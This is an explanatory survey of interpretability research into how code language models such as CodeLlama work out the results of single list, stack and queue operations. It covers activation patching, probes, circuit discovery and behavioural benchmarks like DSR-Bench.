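# How Code Language Models Carry Out Single Data-Structure Operations

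## Operations on stored items, and how a transformer is examined

A language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A code language model is one trained extensively on program source code. Programmers use these models mainly to write software, but the models can also continue a prompt that contains a list of numbers, an instruction that changes the list, and a request for the outcome. To continue such a prompt correctly, the model has to produce the result of the instruction without running a program. Researchers only partly understand how the network computes this within a single prediction, and much of what they know comes from tasks that resemble programming, such as tracking objects in boxes or closing brackets.

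### Lists, stacks, queues and sets

A data structure is an organised collection of items with rules for adding, removing and reading them. Its state is what it holds at one moment, including the order of the items where order matters. *Data Structures*, a chapter of the official tutorial for the programming language Python, defines the operations that matter most here. Each row below starts from the Python list [3, 8, 6].

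| Call | Effect | Value returned | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| append(5) | adds 5 at the end | none | [3, 8, 6, 5] |
| insert(0, 5) | adds 5 at the front | none | [5, 3, 8, 6] |
| pop() | takes off the last item | 6 | [3, 8] |
| pop(0) | takes off the first item | 3 | [8, 6] |
| remove(8) | deletes the first item equal to 8 | none | [3, 6] |

Python counts positions from 0, so position 0 is the front. The pop operation finds its item by position, whereas remove searches for a value. If the value repeats, remove deletes only the first occurrence, so remove(8) turns [3, 8, 6, 8] into [3, 6, 8]. If the value is absent, Python reports an error. Looking up position 1 in the original list gives 8 and leaves the list unchanged.

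Pop has two results, the item it returns and the shortened list it leaves behind. If a test question is about "the result" of pop() on [3, 8, 6], the expected answer could be either 6 or [3, 8]. To give the second answer, the model must write out every remaining item instead of naming just one.

A stack is a collection in which the last item added is the first to leave. A Python list can serve as a stack, with append to add items and pop() to remove them. If 3, 8 and 6 are added in that order, 6 comes off first. In a queue, the first item added is the first to leave, which here is 3. A list can also serve as a queue, with pop(0) to remove items, but this is slow because every remaining element has to shift by one place. The tutorial instead recommends the deque, a separate type with fast additions and removals at both ends. The shifting slows the machine that executes Python, but a model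 predicting text does not shift elements in memory, so experiments are needed to find out whether pop(0) is harder for it than pop().

A set has no order and no duplicates, so {3, 8, 6} and {6, 3, 8} are the same set, and adding another 8 changes nothing. This matters for scoring because a set has several correct written forms, while a list has only one.

### Writing an operation and predicting its result

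A model can be good at using append in a program but poor at working out what append does to a particular list. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) describes the usual setting as generating executable code from a specification in ordinary language. For example, the prompt might ask for a line that adds 5 to the end of a list. The model writes items.append(5) and Python does the appending later, so the model never needs the contents of the list.

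Predicting the result is a different task. The prompt gives the list [3, 8, 6], the call append(5) and a command to print, and the model has to supply [3, 8, 6, 5]. This is a single-step operation, because the prompt states the starting contents in full and applies one change. An operation chain applies several. Starting from [3, 8, 6], the calls append(5), pop(0) and remove(6) produce [3, 8, 6, 5], then [8, 6, 5], then [8, 5], and the two intermediate lists don't appear in the text unless someone writes them out. The single step is the natural place to begin, because a model's failure at one removal would explain at least some of its errors on longer chains. If the model gets the removal right, the cause of those errors must lie in how the steps combine.

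Very little of the detailed work on model internals uses Python lists. The nearest large study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses English prompts. Each prompt describes seven boxes and their contents, then some changes, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The three kinds of change are "put", which adds a new object to a box, "remove", which takes an object out, and "move", which transfers an object between boxes and so amounts to a removal followed by an insertion. If Box 1 starts with a peach, and then a watch is put in and an apple is moved there from Box 0, a correct answer names all three objects.

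Such a box is closer to a set than to a list, because the prompt gives its contents no order and the instructions identify objects by name, never by position. Findings about boxes therefore apply fairly directly to `remove(8)` and only loosely to `pop()`. Miller and colleagues instead studied how models close brackets in unfinished lines of Python such as `print(str(1`. A conventional program can check brackets with a stack, adding an entry at each opening bracket and popping one at each closing bracket, but when all the brackets are of one kind, a count of the open ones works just as well. Success at the task therefore does not show that a model keeps anything like a stack.

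Both groups worked with CodeLlama, a code language model from 2023 that comes up most often in this research. Miller and colleagues list StarCoder, Code Gemma and DeepSeek-Coder as other models of this type. They examined the CodeLlama version with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Tang and colleagues report their main results on a 13-billion-parameter version, which had nontrivial accuracy on single operations and took less computation to run than the largest model they tried. They also cite earlier tests on the same boxes in which training on code significantly improved performance. The best coding models of late 2026 are far stronger than CodeLlama, but researchers still use it because anyone can download it and inspect its internal vectors, which every method described below requires.

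### From prompt to next token

CodeLlama is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation. Tokens do not always match the units a programmer would choose. Miller and colleagues note that when CodeLlama completes print(str(1)) correctly, it produces the two closing brackets as one token.

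Each token then gets a vector, a long row of numbers, looked up in a table. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, and every layer adds something to each vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

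$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $f$ that of the feed-forward layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Because layers add to it and do not overwrite it, a later layer can still pick up what an early one wrote, and an investigator can ask what each component contributed.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a "query" vector at the current position $t$ and a "key" vector at each position $t'$ it can attend to, and gives each position a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of those vectors, so a close match between query and key produces a large weight. The head then sums a third set of vectors, the "values", using these weights and writes the result into the residual stream.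 The feed-forward layer (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention can carry information about the 8 inside the brackets to the end of the prompt.

In a decoder, attention heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. When the prompt gives the list before the call, the vectors computed at the 8 in the list cannot depend on whether remove(8) or append(5) follows, so the network has to combine the list and the operation at a later token. Tang and colleagues similarly note that, because their question about boxes names its box only at the end, no earlier token can hold an answer prepared specifically for that box.

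After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. If the model simply takes the most probable token, that is the first predicted token. The model adds it to the text and repeats the computation to predict the next one. Writing [3, 6] therefore takes several passes, and each pass includes the answer tokens written so far. Which of the answer's tokens depend on the operation varies from case to case.

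### Induction heads

The simplest well-understood copying mechanism consists of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain how a model predicts C next. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, writes information about the preceding token into each position, so the vector at C records that B came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B attends to the position that records a preceding B. The token at that position is C, so the head raises the logit of C. Rai and colleagues give an example with a name split into fragments. After "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the head promotes "urs".

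In a small two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, these two heads are enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models use more components to produce it, though Barez and colleagues regard the principle as the same.

If the prompt contains the list 3 8 6, written without commas, and the answer so far is 3 8, an induction head promotes 6. This is correct for reprinting the list, and also for copying the old items after append(5). After remove(8), the same rule fails once the model has written 3, because the head promotes 8, the item that should have been removed. Commas make the task harder. In [3, 8, 6], a comma comes before both 8 and 6, so matching only the preceding token does not determine which item comes next, and the model needs a longer match or some record of position.

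Copying is nonetheless a large part of what these models do. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training text dataset, had already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. They also found that standard transformers fail on a very simple copying exercise when the vocabulary is large, which they attribute mainly to the output layer, the part that turns the final vector into logits. Finding the right item and outputting it may therefore be separate difficulties.

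### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact off a model's internal vectors. For example, a probe could be trained on the vector at the last token of the prompt to tell whether 8 is still in the list. High accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on shows that the fact can be recovered from the vector.

Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 100 possible objects. A box in their prompts holds at most three objects, so probes that always predicted "absent" would be right at least 97% of the time. They therefore also report accuracy on only the objects that the prompt mentions. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real ones.

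The harder problem is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Suppose that, after remove(8), a probe can still recover the full original list from the final vector. The network may be using that information to work out what remains, or it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. The probe scores the same in both cases. It may also be detecting something correlated with the fact in question, such as the prompt's mention of an 8. To find out whether the model uses a signal, one has to change it and observe the output.

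Activation patching does this by copying vectors from one prompt's run into another's. Rai and colleagues describe three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The capital city of France is", which yields Paris, and the corrupt run replaces France with Italy, which yields Rome. The third run repeats one of these prompts but replaces a single component's output with the vector that component produced on the other prompt. For lists, the two prompts might apply pop(0) to [3, 8, 6] and to [5, 8, 6] and ask the model for the returned item. If patching one attention head changes the answer from 3 to 5, that head carries information about the first item. Activation patching can prove that what a component carries affects the output, but only for the difference between the two prompts.

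Transplanting a corrupt vector into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the component, while transplanting a clean vector into the corrupt run tests how far the component alone can restore the answer. Rai and colleagues advise measuring the gap between the two candidate logits, because a component that raised the logits for 3 and 5 equally would look important if we measured only the logit for 3.

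Path patching restricts the transplant to one connection. Only one chosen downstream component receives the changed vector, while everything else receives the original. This can show that an influence passes through that connection.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component and measures what the model loses, which can prove that the behaviour depends on that component. In an example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a model given the text "< u , v" assigned probability 0.547 to the closing ">". Removing one small piece of a feed-forward layer cut this to 0.158, removing a second piece instead cut it to 0.243, and removing both cut it to 0.046. The prediction depends on these two pieces but not on them alone, since the analysis traced it through 158 such pieces, some of which carry information from the opening bracket to the later position.

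The effect of removing a component depends heavily on what replaces its output. Zeros may put the network in a state that never arose in training, and in that case a drop in performance reflects the disruption as much as the loss of the component. The component's average output over many prompts is usually safer, but if its normal outputs lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no normal output falls. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's real output on another prompt.

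A null result is also weaker than it looks, because models often have more than one way to produce the same answer. The same caution applies to a method that joins probing to ablation. The investigator takes the direction $w$ that a probe has learned and subtracts from the vector $h$ everything that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If subtracting a direction changes the model's answer, the model was using something in that direction, although the subtraction may also have removed other information. If the answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

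Researchers use these interventions to identify a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind a single token, but the answer to a list operation is usually several tokens long.

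## What a correct first token shows

Researchers usually score a single token because this makes the effect of a patch easier to isolate. The logits for that token come from one pass over the prompt, so any difference between two runs must come from the prompt or from the vector the researcher replaced. Once the model has written a token and read it back, differences can also come from that token. A patch that changes the first item of a list, for example, also changes the text from which the model predicts the second, and this is hard to separate from the patch's direct effect on the second item. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), a patching study of how models recall facts, avoids the problem by using only single-word predictions with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token.

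*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, describes a typical way to score activation patching. The experiment patches the last token's vector from a "donor" prompt into a "base" prompt, one layer at a time, and measures how far the model's preference between two answers A and B moves:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{base}}}, \qquad LD = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B)$$

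For lists, the base prompt could ask which item pop(0) returns from [3, 8, 6], and the donor prompt which item pop() returns. The answers are 3 and 6. Suppose the logit of 6 minus the logit of 3 is −4 in the base run, 6 in the donor run and 1 after the patch. Then R is 5/10, so the patch has moved the logit difference halfway from its base value to its donor value. The answer has also flipped, because 6 now has the higher logit. A patch can reverse two logits while making both answers unlikely, so the study counts a flip only if A and B together still hold at least 0.30 of the probability.

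Work on code uses similar comparisons. Miller and colleagues compared the logit of the correct closing brackets with that of a wrong alternative. *Failure by Interference* (2025), also on closing parentheses, gives a component a high score if patching it makes the correct token less probable or a wrong one more probable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, Gemma-2 2B must produce the Python keyword `break` or `continue`. Patching five attention heads together recovered 25.4% of the logit gap between clean and corrupted prompts for `break` (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). The keyword is the complete answer in this task, but the first token of a printed list may not depend on the operation.

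### Which token tests the operation

Suppose the prompt gives the list [3, 8, 6], applies one call to it and asks for the printed list. The last column shows where a model would first go wrong if it ignored the call and copied the old list.

| Call | Correct printed list | First item | Where copying first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| append(5) | [3, 8, 6, 5] | 3 | after 6, which needs a comma and not a bracket |
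| pop() | [3, 8] | 3 | after 8, which needs a bracket and not a comma |
| remove(8) | [3, 6] | 3 | at the second item, 6 and not 8 |
| insert(0, 5) | [5, 3, 8, 6] | 5 | at the first item, 5 and not 3 |
| pop(0) | [8, 6] | 8 | at the first item, 8 and not 3 |

With the list [3, 8, 6], append(5), pop() and remove(8) all leave the first item unchanged, so a model can score 100% on that item without processing the call. The first item does test the operation with insert(0, 5) and pop(0). For pop(0), it tests nearly all of the operation, because once the model has written 8, ordinary copying supplies the 6 and the closing bracket. insert(0, 5) requires one more step. The old list contains no 5 to continue from, so after writing 5 the model has to go back to the start of that list and find the 3.

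If the question asks for the value that pop() returns, the whole answer is the single token 6. This is the most convenient case for a patching experiment, but it still allows shortcuts. A model that always repeated the last list item would be right about pop(), and one that always named the first item would be right about pop(0), which returns 3. Neither habit alone can explain correct answers to both questions on the same list.

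The table treats each number and punctuation mark as one token, but real tokenizers often don't. The first predicted token may be the opening bracket, which is the same for all five calls and so tests only the format. Researchers can put the bracket in the prompt so that the model's first prediction is an item. Numbers with several digits cause a similar problem. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits and the call is insert(0, 35) on [31, 8, 6], the first digit is 3 whether or not the model inserts 35, and only the second digit distinguishes the two cases.

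*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a task of this kind. The model must insert 36 at index 2 of the list [7, 19, 29], and only the exact list [7, 19, 36, 29] counts as correct. The first two items are unchanged, so a first-token score would not test the insertion. Another task is to sort seven numbers. The first item in the sorted list, 53, comes from near the end of the original list, and getting it right requires finding the smallest number.

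### From the first token to the whole list

To print a list correctly, the model has to get every token right in turn. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the correct answer, the probability of exactly that answer is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given that all the earlier ones were correct. No factor is larger than 1, so the whole answer can't be more probable than its first token. If each item comes out right with probability 0.99, and we ignore commas and brackets, a three-item list is right with probability 0.97 and a 50-item list with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Getting all 50 items right nine times out of ten would require a probability of about 0.998 per item.

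These figures assume that each token is sampled from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.99 at every step would make no mistakes. The formula still works for greedy decoding if each factor is the share of test prompts on which the model gets that token right, counting only prompts on which it got every earlier token right.

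The calculation also assumes that every item is equally hard, which is unlikely for a list operation. For pop(0) on a list of 51 items, the model has to apply the operation to find the first item of the answer, but it can copy the other 49. A model could score 0.61 on exact match with a 1% chance of error at each of the 50 items, or with a 39% chance of error at the first item and perfect copying afterwards. Both models would get the same score, although only the second has trouble with pop(0) itself.

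Researchers can score each position with teacher forcing. They append the correct answer to the prompt, run the model once on the whole text, and record the probability it assigns to each correct token. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so one pass gives every factor in the formula. In free generation, those earlier tokens include the model's own output, with any mistakes it contains.

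Teacher forcing and free generation can give very different per-item scores for the same model. Suppose a model fails to apply pop(0) and copies the old 51-item list. Under teacher forcing, it gets the first item wrong, is given the correct one, and copies the remaining 49 correctly, so it scores 98% per item. In free generation, its output stays one item behind the correct list, so if all the items differ, every position is wrong. The exact-match score is zero in both cases. When a program applies several operations in a row, a wrong intermediate list can also cause errors in later steps.

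In a related procedure, Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, ran each saved program back through the model that wrote it, in a single pass, to collect the model's internal vectors. The software used for this pass gave slightly but significantly different token probabilities from the software used for generation, so replaying a model's own text recovers its original internal state only approximately.

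### Circuits that differ by position

The model predicts the second item of its answer at a new token position, with the first item now in its input, so it may use different components. After pop(0), the call must affect the prediction for the model to choose 8, but the model may need only an induction head that continues from the 8 to choose 6. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a circuit that explains the first item also explains the second.

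*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured what researchers lose when they ignore position in the prompt, though not in the answer. Automatic methods score each connection between components by its effect on the output, and often add these scores up over all positions. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another then totals zero and drops out of the circuit. Adding up the scores also lets a connection with small effects at many positions outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

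Both errors were tested in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that it has to complete with the right one of two names. Letting positive and negative scores cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while switching to a different sample of sentences changed 3.9%. The second error changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample. On another task, finishing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, circuits that kept positions separate reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that didn't, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

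The length of the input can also change which components matter. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model. Addition involves no data structure, but its answer, like a printed list, can take several tokens that must come in the right order. Sun divided the problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and scored the importance of more than 79,000 connections for each kind. Based on how the connections ranked, the kinds fell into roughly five families, such as problems where both numbers have the same length and those where the first is longer.

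Accuracy varied along with these families. Putting the longer number second instead of first sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the sum stays the same. Sun suggests that the unstable circuits may cause the errors, but the evidence is correlational. Sun also found the circuits by scoring the next token but measured accuracy by exact match, so an error in a late digit might have little to do with the components that chose the first digit. A list study would have the same problem if it located a circuit at the first item and then used it to explain exact-match errors on long lists.

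### Predicting whether the code will be right

If a model has computed the complete answer by the time it starts writing, its internal state at that point should indicate whether the answer will be correct. The available tests of this idea use models that write whole programs, a very different task from printing the result of one pop(). Most of them report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5.

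Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signals of correctness at the last token of the prompt, before Gemma-2-2b had written anything. The problems came from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 basic Python exercises, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three of its problem's tests. The candidate signals were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The best features predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

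The study still calls its error detection reliable, citing an F1 score of 0.821 for incorrect programs against 0.504 for correct ones. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are incorrect, with recall, the share of incorrect programs that are flagged. Recall was 0.985 and precision 0.703, so the feature flagged most programs, both correct and incorrect. If 70% of the programs were incorrect, a rule that flagged every program would also score 0.82. The signal is weak by AUROC, which is the better measure.

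Tahimic and Cheng also added the direction of a separate feature to the residual stream, which fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing the direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The damaged outputs were often just comments or empty strings, which suggests that the direction is necessary for writing code at all. This does not show that the model represents in advance whether the code will work.

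Klassert compared early and late tokens directly in four recent open models. Each model wrote ten answers to every problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic tasks, and the benchmark's tests decided which were correct. Klassert then trained classifiers on the final-layer vector at different tokens, keeping all the answers to a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. These are the AUROC scores:

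| Model | First token of the answer | Last token of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.903 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.861 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.891 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct (32B) | 0.817 | 0.854 |

The surprisingly high first-token scores don't show that the model has already worked out its program. If two answers to the same problem begin with the same token, the model's vectors at that token are identical, because it has read the same text. The classifier must then give both answers the same score, even if one later passes the tests and the other fails. The score therefore probably reflects, in large part, how hard the problem is for the model. In a list experiment, a probe could similarly do well by detecting that the list is long.

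On BigCodeBench, whose programs depend heavily on software libraries, the scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.65 at the first token and between 0.64 and 0.73 at the last token of the code. Giving the classifier both tokens did not consistently improve the scores.

It also isn't clear that the end of the code is always the best place to look. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) gave finished programs to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama. They tried 576 configurations on these models, looking for a direction in the internal vectors that separated correct programs from incorrect ones. The test was to pick a correct program out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

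One of the simplest methods uses the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. On BigCodeBench, this method was 71–77% accurate when averaging over all the program's tokens and 48–54% accurate when using only the last. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using the last token worked better, with 65–75% accuracy against 50–64%. A direction learned from one kind of data also transferred poorly to another. Average accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 52% to 22%, about the level of guessing, when the training programs came from a synthetic set.

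One of their controls, which is especially relevant to small list errors, used pairs of programs that differed only by a single inserted fault, such as a plus changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs told the correct program from the faulty one in new pairs of the same kind 83.3% of the time, but picked the correct program from the benchmark's own candidates only 19.6% of the time. A probe that detects one kind of mistake may therefore be useless for the mistakes a model makes itself.

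Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, asked the narrower question of whether the next token will be right. They recorded which tokens each attention head attended to while StarCoder2 models completed Java code, grouped similar patterns, and trained a classifier on the groups. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier's accuracy was 55–70%, lowest on tasks such as variable names and text strings and highest on the ends of lines. Switching off selected heads at line ends increased correct predictions by a net of up to 271 out of 2,000, but switching off too many made every prediction wrong. Katzy and colleagues did not separate the first token of a variable name from the later ones, so their result cannot show whether an early token is easier to judge.

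### Direct tests of push, pop, enqueue and dequeue

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have patched or probed a pretrained code model while it works out the result of a push, pop, enqueue or dequeue, and scored the first token of its answer. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. It could patch activations in an open model such as CodeLlama between prompts that call pop() and pop(0) on the same list, then compare the logits of the two possible return values.

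Existing studies each cover part of this. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) asks models for the final queue after a series of enqueue and dequeue operations, but doesn't examine their internal computation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) patches a model while it writes a Python stack class with push and pop methods, and measures the share of output lines that look like code. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to judge generated programs from graphs of the model's internal computation, so it also concerns writing code. Tang and colleagues examine how CodeLlama handles insertion and removal internally, but with objects in boxes.

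The work that comes closest to Python lists is by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They start from a basic difficulty: if a network simply added up the vectors for 3, 8 and 6, then [3, 8, 6] and [6, 8, 3] would look the same to it. Their hypothesis is that the network first combines each item with its position, so that the vector for the whole list is approximately

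$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ represents an item, $r_i$ represents its position, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result to fit the network's own format. When McCoy and colleagues replaced a network's vectors with ones computed from this formula, its behaviour changed little, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in large language models.

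The researchers also edited the vectors in GPT-OSS-20b, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, during a code-execution task, for example by moving a letter from one Python list to another. The model then behaved as if the prompt had placed the letter there. This is good evidence that the model uses its record of which item is where. It doesn't show how the model would carry out a pop, because the researchers made the change themselves.

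Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, studied a task close to the other half of pop, which is finding the item to return. Their prompts contain a table of people and ask for one detail about the first or last person listed, much as pop(0) and pop() return the first or last item. They took the model's internal state from a prompt that selected Alice and asked for her job, and put it into a run that asked for Bob's city from a different table. The model then gave Alice's city as listed in the second table, in every case for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B and in 83.3% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B. If the state had contained the finished answer, the model should have named Alice's job.

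So the transplanted state specified which record to read, and the model then looked up the value. A code model might answer a question about pop() in the same two steps, first marking the last position and then fetching the 6. But none of these three models was built specifically for code, and a lookup doesn't remove anything from the data, as pop() does.

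## Behavioural tests: how accuracy depends on the operation and the length

A question about a list can get harder because the list is longer, so that remove(8) applies to 30 items instead of three. It can also get harder because there are more calls, so that the model has to work out the combined effect of 30 changes. Behavioural tests, which score a model's answers without examining its internal vectors, are most useful when they vary only the list length or only the number of calls. If a test increases both together, it is impossible to tell from the scores which one caused the errors.

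### Single operations and sequences in DSR-Bench

DSR-Bench, the benchmark used in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, contains 4,140 problems on 20 data structures and 35 operations. Each prompt describes the structure and its operations in English, then lists the starting contents and the changes. The model must give the outcome, and only an exactly correct answer counts. These tasks are closer to Python list operations than tasks about objects in boxes are, but the prompts contain no Python.

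Problems are short (5–10), medium (11–20) or long (21–30), where length is the number of stored items for a single operation and the number of operations for a compound task. The array tasks are all single operations, and deletion works like Python's remove. The stack and queue tasks are all compound, so no task consists of a single pop from a given stack. Instead, the model starts from an empty structure, applies a random sequence of additions and removals, and reports what is left.

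The table gives the short, medium and long scores, in that order, for Llama-3.3 70B (2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the 13 models tested.

| Task | What grows | Llama-3.3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array access | stored items | 1.00, 0.56, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Array search | stored items | 0.97, 0.90, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
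| Array insertion | stored items | 0.76, 0.78, 0.29 | 0.91, 0.79, 0.54 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Array deletion | stored items | 0.81, 0.68, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Stack sequence | operations | 0.09, 0.04, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.49, 0.18 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Queue sequence | operations | 0.58, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.82, 0.59, 0.19 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

Each score is an average of three runs on about 30 problems, so the difference between 0.76 and 0.78 for insertion could be chance, but the fall to 0.29 is too large for that.

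GPT-5's perfect scores are weak evidence of what a model can compute in a single prediction, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model. It generates intermediate text before its answer and can use that text to record each new state of the stack. Llama-3.3 and GPT-4.1 were instructed to add no extra text, so their scores are closer to a test of what the network can compute without intermediate text.

GPT-5 also has the best score on the benchmark's challenge set, but that score is only 0.46. The set consists of harder structures, such as priority queues and self-balancing trees, on which GPT-5's scores range from 0.98 to 0.00. It contains no arrays, plain stacks or plain queues, so the 0.46 is not evidence that GPT-5 has trouble with lists.

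As lists get longer, Llama-3.3 gets much worse at access, which looks up an item by position, but hardly any worse at search, which looks for a value. Deletion also starts from a value, yet its accuracy falls to 0.44 on long lists. One likely reason is that the model has to print all the remaining items. With about 25 items to print, an error rate of about 3% per item would lower accuracy to 0.44, even if the model always found the right item to delete.

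Which operation is harder also depends on the model, so a result from one model about insertion or deletion may not hold for another. GPT-4.1 never fails at deletion, but its accuracy drops to 0.54 on long insertions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 1.00 on long insertions and 0.77 on long deletions.

### Why the sequences are harder

Long answers can't explain the low stack scores, because every pop shortens the answer. A sequence of 15 pushes and 10 pops leaves only five items to print.

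Accuracy also falls much faster with length than it would if the model applied the operations one by one with a constant chance of error. In that case, the chances of success for each operation would multiply. GPT-4.1's score of 0.97 on short stack sequences would imply an error rate of about 0.4% per operation and a score of roughly 0.90 on long sequences, but its actual score there is 0.18. With only 30 problems, the true short score could be as low as about 0.83, which would still predict about 0.53 on long sequences.

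Writing out the steps removes most of the errors on short stack and queue sequences. When the answer format included a field for intermediate steps, Llama-3.3's score on short stack sequences rose from 0.09 to 0.88, and its queue score rose from 0.58 to 0.93. Array deletion improved only from 0.81 to 0.92, and insertion from 0.76 to 0.78. Once the current contents are in the text, each push or pop is a single-step operation, which Llama-3.3 can usually do, but it mainly has trouble combining several operations without writing out the steps.

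Exact match also gives no credit for the many wrong answers that are nearly correct. On short queue problems, GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 by exact match but 0.96 on a similarity measure based on the number of character edits needed to correct the answer. Its wrong answers must therefore have averaged about 0.78 on that measure, which would fit a single missing or extra item in an otherwise correct list.

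The benchmark also separates writing an operation from predicting its result. GPT-4.1 wrote correct programs more reliably than it worked out their output. On short queue problems, it scored 0.98 when it wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it, but 0.89 when it had to write the program and work out the output itself. For hash maps, which store values under keys, it scored 1.00 with the interpreter and 0.09 without it.

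### Long lists without any operation

Long inputs can cause errors even when the operation leaves the data unchanged. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings made of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long, and on converting Python lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew. The study suggests that the models may have learned a copying rule that works only within some range of lengths.

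Repetition made copying harder too. When the researchers built strings by repeating a short pattern and randomly flipping some of the symbols, accuracy fell as the number of repeats rose. An induction head would be expected to have this problem, because it finds its place by matching the preceding tokens and many places in such a string look alike, but the behavioural result doesn't establish that induction heads are responsible. Because copying itself can fail, a test of deletion on a 300-item list needs a control in which the model only reprints the list.

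### Counting from the end of a list

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that models are much worse at finding items by counting back from the end of a list than by counting forward from the start. They used lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and put three worked examples before each question. The questions asked either for the item at a given position, such as the "2nd position from the end", or for the position of a given item. Positions were counted forward or backward, from either an end of the list or another item.

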